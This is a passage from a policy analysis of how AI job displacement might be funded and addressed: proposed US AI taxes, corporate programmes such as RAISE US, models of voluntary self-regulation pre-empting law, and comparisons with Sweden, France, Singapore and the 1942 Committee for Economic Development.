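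A tax that customers bear can still be worthwhile, because the money reaches displaced workers either way, but it weakens the claim that AI companies would be paying their fair share. A tax on unusually high profits, like one of Kelly's three, would be harder to pass on, but it would raise nothing from a company that makes no profit.

Economists also worry about taxing business inputs, since the tax then adds to costs at every later stage of production. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, want governments to distinguish AI services that people buy for themselves from productive investments. (Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, which had no input into the analysis.) That is sensible advice for raising revenue, but a tax confined to services people buy for themselves, such as an AI tutor, would miss most of the displacement,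 because a system that replaces workers such as claims clerks is a business input.

### Would a tax slow AI down or drive it abroad?

*A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues that taxing the computing power behind AI could slow innovation and make the American economy less productive. At the rates Casar proposes, the tax would have little effect on layoffs. The insurer would still save $18,800 a year on each clerk, so it would go ahead with the layoffs. American employers already pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most salaries, or $4,590 for a clerk on $60,000, but no similar tax on software. A $1,200 charge would narrow that gap without closing it. Rates several times higher might well discourage useful products, especially those that save customers only a little.

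A fixed tax per token becomes a larger share of the bill as prices fall. A charge of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10 but doubles a price of $1. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, raises this objection to token taxes in general. The objection does not apply to Casar's bill, which taxes a percentage of the value, although that tax's revenue would shrink if prices fell faster than use grew.

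Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, fears that a tax would send AI development abroad, particularly to China: "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere" (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). The risk depends on what the government taxes. An operator can avoid a tax on data centres by building the next one in Canada. If the government taxes sales to American customers instead, a developer can't avoid the tax by moving its computers, provided that foreign sellers have to pay too. A token tax that foreign developers could ignore would have the same flaw as the coal royalty, which non-union mines did not pay.

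The taxed unit is also hard to define. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that anyone can say what counts as one token. Developers do count tokens when they bill customers, but each splits text into tokens differently, and a company could change its method to reduce its tax. Revenue is harder to redefine, which is a good reason for Casar's second measure.

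Some critics think it is too early for any special tax. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call that the worst predictions for jobs "haven't really materialized". This is a stronger objection to large permanent taxes than to charges that grow with the damage. Experience-rated unemployment tax costs an employer little if it makes few layoffs, and Casar's rates rise only if unemployment does. But unemployment is a poor trigger when graduates settle for worse jobs, because they don't count as unemployed. Anthropic's framework has the same problem.

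OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer *Fortune*'s questions about whether they support the proposed taxes. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, a smaller search company, said the company was willing to pay a 10% token tax, more than three times the rate Casar proposes.

### Will the money reach displaced workers?

Governments can also spend the money on something else. American states receive money from tobacco taxes and the 1998 settlement with cigarette companies, and public health groups wanted much of it to go to preventing smoking. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids reported that states expected to collect almost $26 billion from these sources in the 2024 budget year and planned to spend less than 3% of it on preventing smoking and helping people quit.

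Unemployment insurance money has much stronger protection. Federal law generally limits states to spending their unemployment funds on benefits, so a governor facing a deficit cannot use the money to repair roads. The four plans differ in how they restrict spending. Kelly's fund has a list of purposes broad enough to include entrepreneurship. Sanders leaves Congress to divide the money among cash payments, health care, education and housing.

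Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, criticize lawmakers for choosing a tax before deciding what it should achieve. The plans support this criticism. If the aim is to discourage needless layoffs, the employer should pay, as Blanchard and Tirole recommend. If the aim is to make those who profit contribute, the tax has to cover developers. If the aim is only to help people who lose their jobs, a broad payroll charge like Sweden's is easier to collect than any tax on AI, though workers would pay for some of it through lower wages.

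### The rules against the four tests

Every arrangement in the table already binds firms or would if Congress passed it, while almost none of the companies' own pledges are binding. The weak point is measurement, since governments have usually been no better than companies at building a comparison group into their programmes from the start.

| Arrangement | Does the money match the harm? | Does the promise bind? | Is control separate from the payer? | Is there a comparison group? |
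|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish councils | Enough for ordinary layoffs, less so for mass layoffs | Yes, through collective agreements | Shared between employers and unions | Only in occasional studies |
| French duty | No. About two months' minimum wage per job, mostly spent on other people | Yes, by statute | Partly. The prefect must agree, but the company negotiates the plan | No. Officials count jobs |
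| US unemployment insurance | Part of lost pay, usually for up to 26 weeks | Yes, by statute | Yes. States set benefits and judge claims | Only in outside studies |
| Kelly's fund | At least 75% of pay for 26 weeks, but future revenue is uncertain | If passed | Yes. A council would oversee it | Possible, if the council chooses grant recipients by lottery |
| Casar's tax | Grows with unemployment, but pays for jobs instead of lost earnings | If passed | Yes. A new federal agency would run it | Possible, if some areas start before others |
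| Sanders's fund | Potentially huge, but with no special share for displaced workers | If passed | Yes. Public commissioners would control it | Difficult, because everyone could benefit at once |
| Wyden's plan | Better benefits for all, with extra for workers displaced by AI | If passed | Yes. Government would set the rules | Possible for transition wages, if states start at different times |

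## Do company programmes replace public policy or prepare it?

Congress has passed none of the proposed AI taxes, while companies have already started paying for pilots. Their programmes may be one reason lawmakers feel able to wait, or they may help lawmakers learn what works. If company programmes replace public policy, we would expect support for new laws and public training budgets to fall as the programmes grow. If they prepare it, we would expect governments to adopt the measures that do well in pilots and drop the rest.

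The evidence from 2026 is inconclusive. Between June and October, RAISE US attracted more than $200 million in new commitments, members of Congress published four plans to make AI companies pay, and California passed its disclosure law. Company money therefore did not end the demand for legislation. But the same public alarm probably prompted both the commitments and the legislative activity, and lawmakers might have done more if the companies had committed less. It is also too early for any government to have copied a successful pilot.

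### Volunteering just enough

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) developed a three-stage model of how voluntary programmes could head off a law. They wanted to explain why firms cut pollution when no law requires them to.

1. Firms choose how much to do voluntarily, and cannot take it back.
2. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigners must pay to inform and organise people, and then to lobby. Firms lobby against them, and the strength of any law depends on the pressure from each side.
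3. Firms go back to competing with each other, with whatever extra costs they now have.

Because campaigning is expensive, the public will settle for less than a law would give it. Firms can therefore offer just enough to make a campaign not worthwhile. Suppose campaigners could win a levy worth $300 million to displaced workers by spending $80 million. The net gain would be $220 million, so a company programme worth slightly more than that to the workers would be enough to head off the campaign.

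| | Help for workers | Cost of campaigning | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies offer nothing, and campaigners win a levy | $300 million | $80 million | $220 million |
| Companies volunteer $240 million, and nobody campaigns | $240 million | None | $240 million |
| Companies volunteer $240 million, and campaigners win a top-up | $310 million | $70 million | $240 million |

Once the companies have volunteered $240 million, campaigners would gain nothing more by fighting for a levy, so they don't campaign. The companies save at least $60 million, plus whatever they would have spent on fighting the levy. The workers' side is also $20 million better off than if it had fought for a levy without a voluntary offer. An offer of $220 million would not have been enough, because campaigners would have taken it and fought for more.

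Maxwell and colleagues prove that when firms pre-empt a law with a voluntary programme, firms and campaigners both gain, as long as neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other's works. This result supports company programmes, but only in comparison with the law that campaigners would actually get. In the model, that law is weaker than the best one for society, because each member of a large public is tempted to leave the campaigning to others. A voluntary programme may be even weaker than that law.

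The proof also holds only if firms cannot withdraw what they volunteered. The paper's examples include pollution controls built into a factory and legal rights sold to an environmental group. Most of the AI pledges are much easier to reverse. If the companies paid $240 million until the campaign broke up and then cut their offer to $50 million, workers would be $170 million worse off each year than if they had won the levy, and would have to organise again.

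The theory also predicts that people who find it hard to organise will get small offers. If the same campaign cost $260 million, the companies could stop it with little more than $40 million. If it cost over $300 million, nobody would campaign and the companies would not need to offer anything. Dismissed clerks are hard to organise because they are scattered across many employers, seldom belong to a union and often cannot prove why they lost their jobs. Graduates who were never hired may not know that they have something in common.

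Firms can pre-empt a law more easily by working together, because a company acting alone would rather let its rivals pay for the programme that keeps the law away. RAISE US partly solves this problem by collecting money from many competitors. PYMNTS reports that Raimondo calls it the first effort she knows of in which technology rivals "put aside their competition" to write large cheques. In the model, such cooperation also benefits the public, provided that the firms' promises are binding.

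Some evidence on pollution supports the theory. US releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no law limited them. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. Maxwell and colleagues treat higher membership as a sign that a law was more likely. They adjusted for income, population and other differences between states, and for the possibility that pollution affects where environmentalists live. Still, factories in these states may have been cleaner for reasons unrelated to the threat of a law.

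If the theory is right, company programmes depend largely on the threat of legislation. Lawmakers who dropped their AI bills because companies were being generous would remove the companies' main reason to stay generous.

In Egorov and Harstad's later paper, *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), the possibility of self-regulation reduces administrative costs but also causes delays. Delays can be expensive for displaced workers. If the rate from the first eleven months of 2026 continued, employers would attribute another 155,000 job cuts to AI during each year that Congress waited.

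### How voters, activists and officials react

Pre-emption works only if voluntary programmes make people want less regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much tougher environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

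The result for activists is perhaps the most surprising, because they care about the issue and might be expected to recognise a token effort. The result for officials matters most in practice, because they write and enforce the rules. In an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra says firms may be trying to signal that they are solving the problem themselves. He suggests that stock exchanges' automatic trading halts may similarly head off a tax.

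However, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that when companies announce they are adopting a contested practice, such as selling cage-free eggs, public support for a law requiring it can increase. The effect depends on a person's politics.

The two findings may be compatible because they concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than what companies were already doing, whereas Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make the companies' existing practice compulsory. A company that sells cage-free eggs shows that doing so is feasible, which is a good argument for requiring it of every company. But its example may also make a ban on keeping hens in large sheds seem unnecessary.

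If the same pattern holds for AI, a RAISE US pilot of wage insurance could increase support for public wage insurance while reducing support for a tax on AI companies or limits on layoffs. Company programmes would then prepare some policies and replace others. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI and jobs, but a test would be cheap. Researchers could tell a random half of a survey sample about RAISE US and then ask everyone about Kelly's and Casar's taxes.

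Dana and Nadler also suggest that legislators could use companies' endorsements, but AI developers have so far given them little to use. Amodei's suggested 3% charge, Anthropic's "fair share" promise and Altman's proposed fund make taxing AI more respectable, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly backed any of the 2026 tax bills. Endorsing Casar's 3% tax could do more for displaced workers than another $100 million pledge.

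### What the pilots can prepare

The people behind RAISE US say they want governments to take over the measures that work. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they expect federal action to be necessary to extend those measures to other states and to employers who did not volunteer. Raimondo expects the federal government to step in if many jobs disappear at once, and hopes "they'll look to our work".

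The plan has some sensible features. Governors who have run a pilot know how to administer it and can defend it to other governors. States also pay part of the cost, which gives them a reason to care about the results. However, a state could fund its share by cutting an existing course. If Maryland moved $10 million from its community colleges to match $10 million from RAISE US, spending on help for workers would rise by $10 million, not $20 million, and the state would have given the group's employer members some influence over its own money. RAISE US could prevent this by requiring states to maintain their existing budgets.

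Some of the pilots match bills already before Congress. Kelly's bill would greatly expand national service jobs. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, thinks such jobs could give young people squeezed out by AI a chance to gain experience. Maryland's service year could show whether they do. If the state chose among applicants by lottery, Congress would learn how much a year in a hospital or clinic raises a school-leaver's later earnings.

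Pilot results may arrive too late to guide Congress. A pilot that enrolled people throughout 2027 and tracked each of them for two years would finish collecting data at the end of 2029, and analysis would take longer. By then RAISE US will have spent most or all of its first $500 million. In *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* (Chalfant, 2026), Raimondo says that companies will take time to reorganise around AI, so "we have a bit of time". She may be right, but if she is wrong, Congress will have to act without the results.

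Congress also should not wait for a pilot when good evidence already exists. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) has shown that wage insurance gets displaced workers around 50 back into jobs sooner. A new pilot could usefully test whether it also helps 30-year-olds, but that should not delay offering it to people over 50.

Company programmes also prepare only the policies that someone chose to test. Raimondo and her colleagues are not keen on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because they think work provides more than wages, so their pilots concentrate on getting people into new jobs. Jack Malde, a workforce researcher who was about to join the Windfall Trust, an AI-focused think tank, told *The New York Times* that long-term income support might be needed even with better programmes for helping people change jobs. Anthropic's research fund has invited proposals to test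 basic income, which may fill this gap. But if it funded none of them, a future Congress would know much more about training than about cash payments.

### The precedent of 1942

Raimondo compares RAISE US to the Committee for Economic Development, which leaders of large businesses formed in 1942. They feared that millions of returning soldiers would find no work once the government stopped buying tanks and aircraft. Under Paul Hoffman, head of the carmaker Studebaker, the committee helped set up nearly 3,000 local groups that urged employers to plan new products and work out how many people they could hire. Its economists also studied what the government should do about taxes, inflation and employment.

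The committee did help prepare public policy. Its members influenced the Employment Act of 1946, which made the federal government responsible for promoting high employment and created the president's Council of Economic Advisers. But the final act omitted the original bill's declaration that everyone able to work had a right to a job, which suggests that business leaders who help prepare a law may also help weaken it.

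The government paid for most of the help. The GI Bill of 1944 offered veterans $20 a week for up to a year while they looked for work, and paid for the education or training of about 7.8 million of them. Families had also saved a lot during the war and were eager to buy cars and houses. Unemployment averaged only about 4% in 1946, but it is hard to say how much the committee contributed to that.

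The comparison therefore supports a modest version of Raimondo's case. Business planning worked alongside a very large public programme, and neither replaced the other. But employers in 1945 wanted to hire because they had customers waiting. RAISE US has a harder job, since some of its members expect to need fewer workers.

### Raimondo and the Kelly bill

In June 2026 Chalfant asked Raimondo about the US government taking stakes in big AI companies. Raimondo said she was speaking as a former governor and cabinet member, because RAISE US, which is funded by companies, was "not planning to wade into the national tax debate" at that point. She then said government ownership made her "queasy" and sounded to her like socialism.

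On 24 September Senator Mark Kelly published a list of supporters of his bill. Raimondo was first on the list, this time as chief executive of RAISE US. She urged lawmakers to act now and applauded Kelly "for his legislation to make sure that AI works for working people". Her statement does not mention the bill's taxes on AI companies and digital advertising.

Other supporters said more directly that companies should pay. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, praised the bill for making "a Big Tech tax" contribute to workers and communities. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, said the companies bringing in AI should pay to fix the harm it causes. Regina Romero, the mayor of Tucson, also wanted AI corporations to pay.

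Raimondo did not quite reverse her position. Her June answer was about public ownership, which Kelly does not propose, and she had left room to change her mind. Boak reported on the same day that RAISE US was exploring changes to corporate taxes, but to encourage firms to keep people in work, not to raise money from AI developers. The simplest reading of her September statement is that she supports what Kelly wants to fund but would rather not discuss who should pay for it.

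The head of a group funded by Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft endorsed a bill that would probably tax several of its donors, and they do not seem to have punished her for it. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, joined RAISE US within five weeks. This is some evidence against the view that company money replaces public policy. Weingarten's statement is stronger evidence, because AI companies fund her union's academy and she still named the tax as a reason to support the bill.

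But Raimondo may also be silent on the tax because she depends on the companies that would pay it. Her statement shows that RAISE US favours better help for workers, which hardly anyone opposes. The harder questions are whether AI companies should pay for it and how much. RAISE US's policy lab could answer them without using corporate money. If it compares the taxes in the four plans and publishes its findings, including any that its donors dislike, it will have prepared public policy in a way that few company-funded groups do.

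### What governments did in the meantime

Raimondo told Allen that action in Washington "isn't remotely keeping pace" with people's anxiety about AI, and that RAISE US exists to fill the gap. That gap predates the companies' programmes. Congress passed the first version of its main training law in 1973 and has since cut the funding heavily. TAA closed to newly displaced workers in 2022. For fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to merge several training programmes into one grant and cut their funding by about $1.6 billion.

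RAISE US cannot have caused any of this, because all of it happened before June 2026. But company money could replace only a small part of a large federal cut. A $1.6 billion cut would be 10 to 13 times what RAISE US plans to spend each year from its first budget. The risk is that a future administration will cite the companies' programmes when it proposes the next cut. Donors could make this harder by saying publicly, before any such proposal, that their money is not a reason to cut public spending.

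The Labor Department has done more to gather information than to help workers. It is setting up a data hub to study AI's effects on work. Raimondo has met Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, and says they agree on much of the approach. The hub would be more useful if it could match developers' usage records with payroll data.

States have acted faster, but their measures are also cheap. New York and California have adopted disclosure rules, and Connecticut has big plans to train people to work with AI, according to Lockhart (2026), in *CT redoubles efforts to equip workforce for AI economy*. Disclosure and training are worthwhile, but neither provides income to dismissed workers. A single state may hesitate to fund income support by taxing AI, for fear of losing employers to its neighbours.

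### Singapore's company training committees

In Singapore, government, employers and unions share responsibility for preparing each firm's workers for new technology. The National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), the country's union federation, began setting up company training committees in 2019, and more than 2,000 companies now have one. On these committees, managers and union representatives discuss how the business will change, which jobs will be affected and what training staff will need.

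Public money gives employers a reason to take part. Since 2022, a company with a committee has been able to apply for a grant covering up to 70% of a project's cost. An insurer that spent S$100,000 on redesigning its clerks' jobs around an AI system could get S$70,000 back. In return, the company must show that workers will benefit, for example through higher pay or a better career path. NTUC's employment institute administers the grant, so the employer cannot decide alone whom to train with the money.

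An American version of the NTUC committees would improve on most of the 2026 pledges, because it would involve workers' representatives before the employer had decided whom to dismiss. It would also fund redeployment. But a committee can't stop a layoff, and an employer that plans to replace its clerks doesn't have to form one. NTUC's published results are mostly counts of committees, projects and workers, without a comparison group.

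The arrangement also relies on unusually close relations between unions and government. Several NTUC leaders have served as ministers, and strikes are very rare. An American union might bargain harder, but most American firms have no union to form a committee with. A law could let staff elect representatives instead.

Singapore's company committees do little for someone who has already lost a job, so in April 2025 the government began paying lower- and middle-income people who lose their jobs involuntarily up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work. Despite its strong dislike of unemployment benefits, Singapore found that workplace training could not replace them.

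### Which tasks belong to companies, and which to government?

Companies have an advantage where a task depends on knowledge or jobs that only they have. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a study in which an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support agents resolve 15% more problems an hour. At that rate, 87 agents can do the work of 100. The employer can move the other 13 to new duties, shorten everyone's hours, take on more customers or dismiss 13 people. Someone who knows the business can make that choice better than any outside programme.

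Governments have an advantage where help must reach everyone or where every firm must take part. Most tasks need something from both.

| Task | Who is best placed to do it | What it needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of what new AI systems can do | Developers | A public body to receive the warning and act on it |
| Notice of job cuts | Adopters | A legal deadline, with penalties for missing it |
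| Data on how firms use AI | Developers and adopters | A statistical agency to link it with pay and employment |
| Redeployment | Adopters | Taxes and benefits that do not reward dismissal |
| Pilots | Companies and states together | Public earnings records to measure the results |
| Income support for all displaced workers | Government | Accurate payroll records |
| Taxation | Government | Honest reports of revenue and AI use |
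| Rules that bind every firm | Government | Advice on what is workable |

The companies cannot provide income support, mainly because of its size and timing. If unemployment reached 10%, the second level in Anthropic's policy framework, about 17 million Americans would be out of work. If half of them drew $400 a week for 26 weeks, the benefits would cost about $88 billion, 120 times what all donors have promised to RAISE US. The need would also come when many companies' profits were falling. A government can borrow in a slump and repay later, and it already has the wage records to check who qualifies.

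Companies could afford more than they have pledged, but they cannot make their rivals pay. Britain's largest gambling firms had the same problem before the government imposed a levy, and their history is a fair guide to how voluntary programmes and public policy can follow each other. The firms' donations paid for services that might not otherwise have existed, but may also have made it easier for the government to delay the levy.

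Voluntary pilots are also a poor test of rules meant for firms that would not volunteer. An employer that joins a redeployment pilot probably wants to keep its staff, so the results may reveal little about an insurer that wants to dismiss 200 clerks. Only a government can test a rule on reluctant employers. A state could require every large employer in a randomly chosen half of its counties to offer dismissed workers any suitable vacancy first. If, after a year, a larger share of workers had kept a job there than in the other counties, the state could extend the rule to them.
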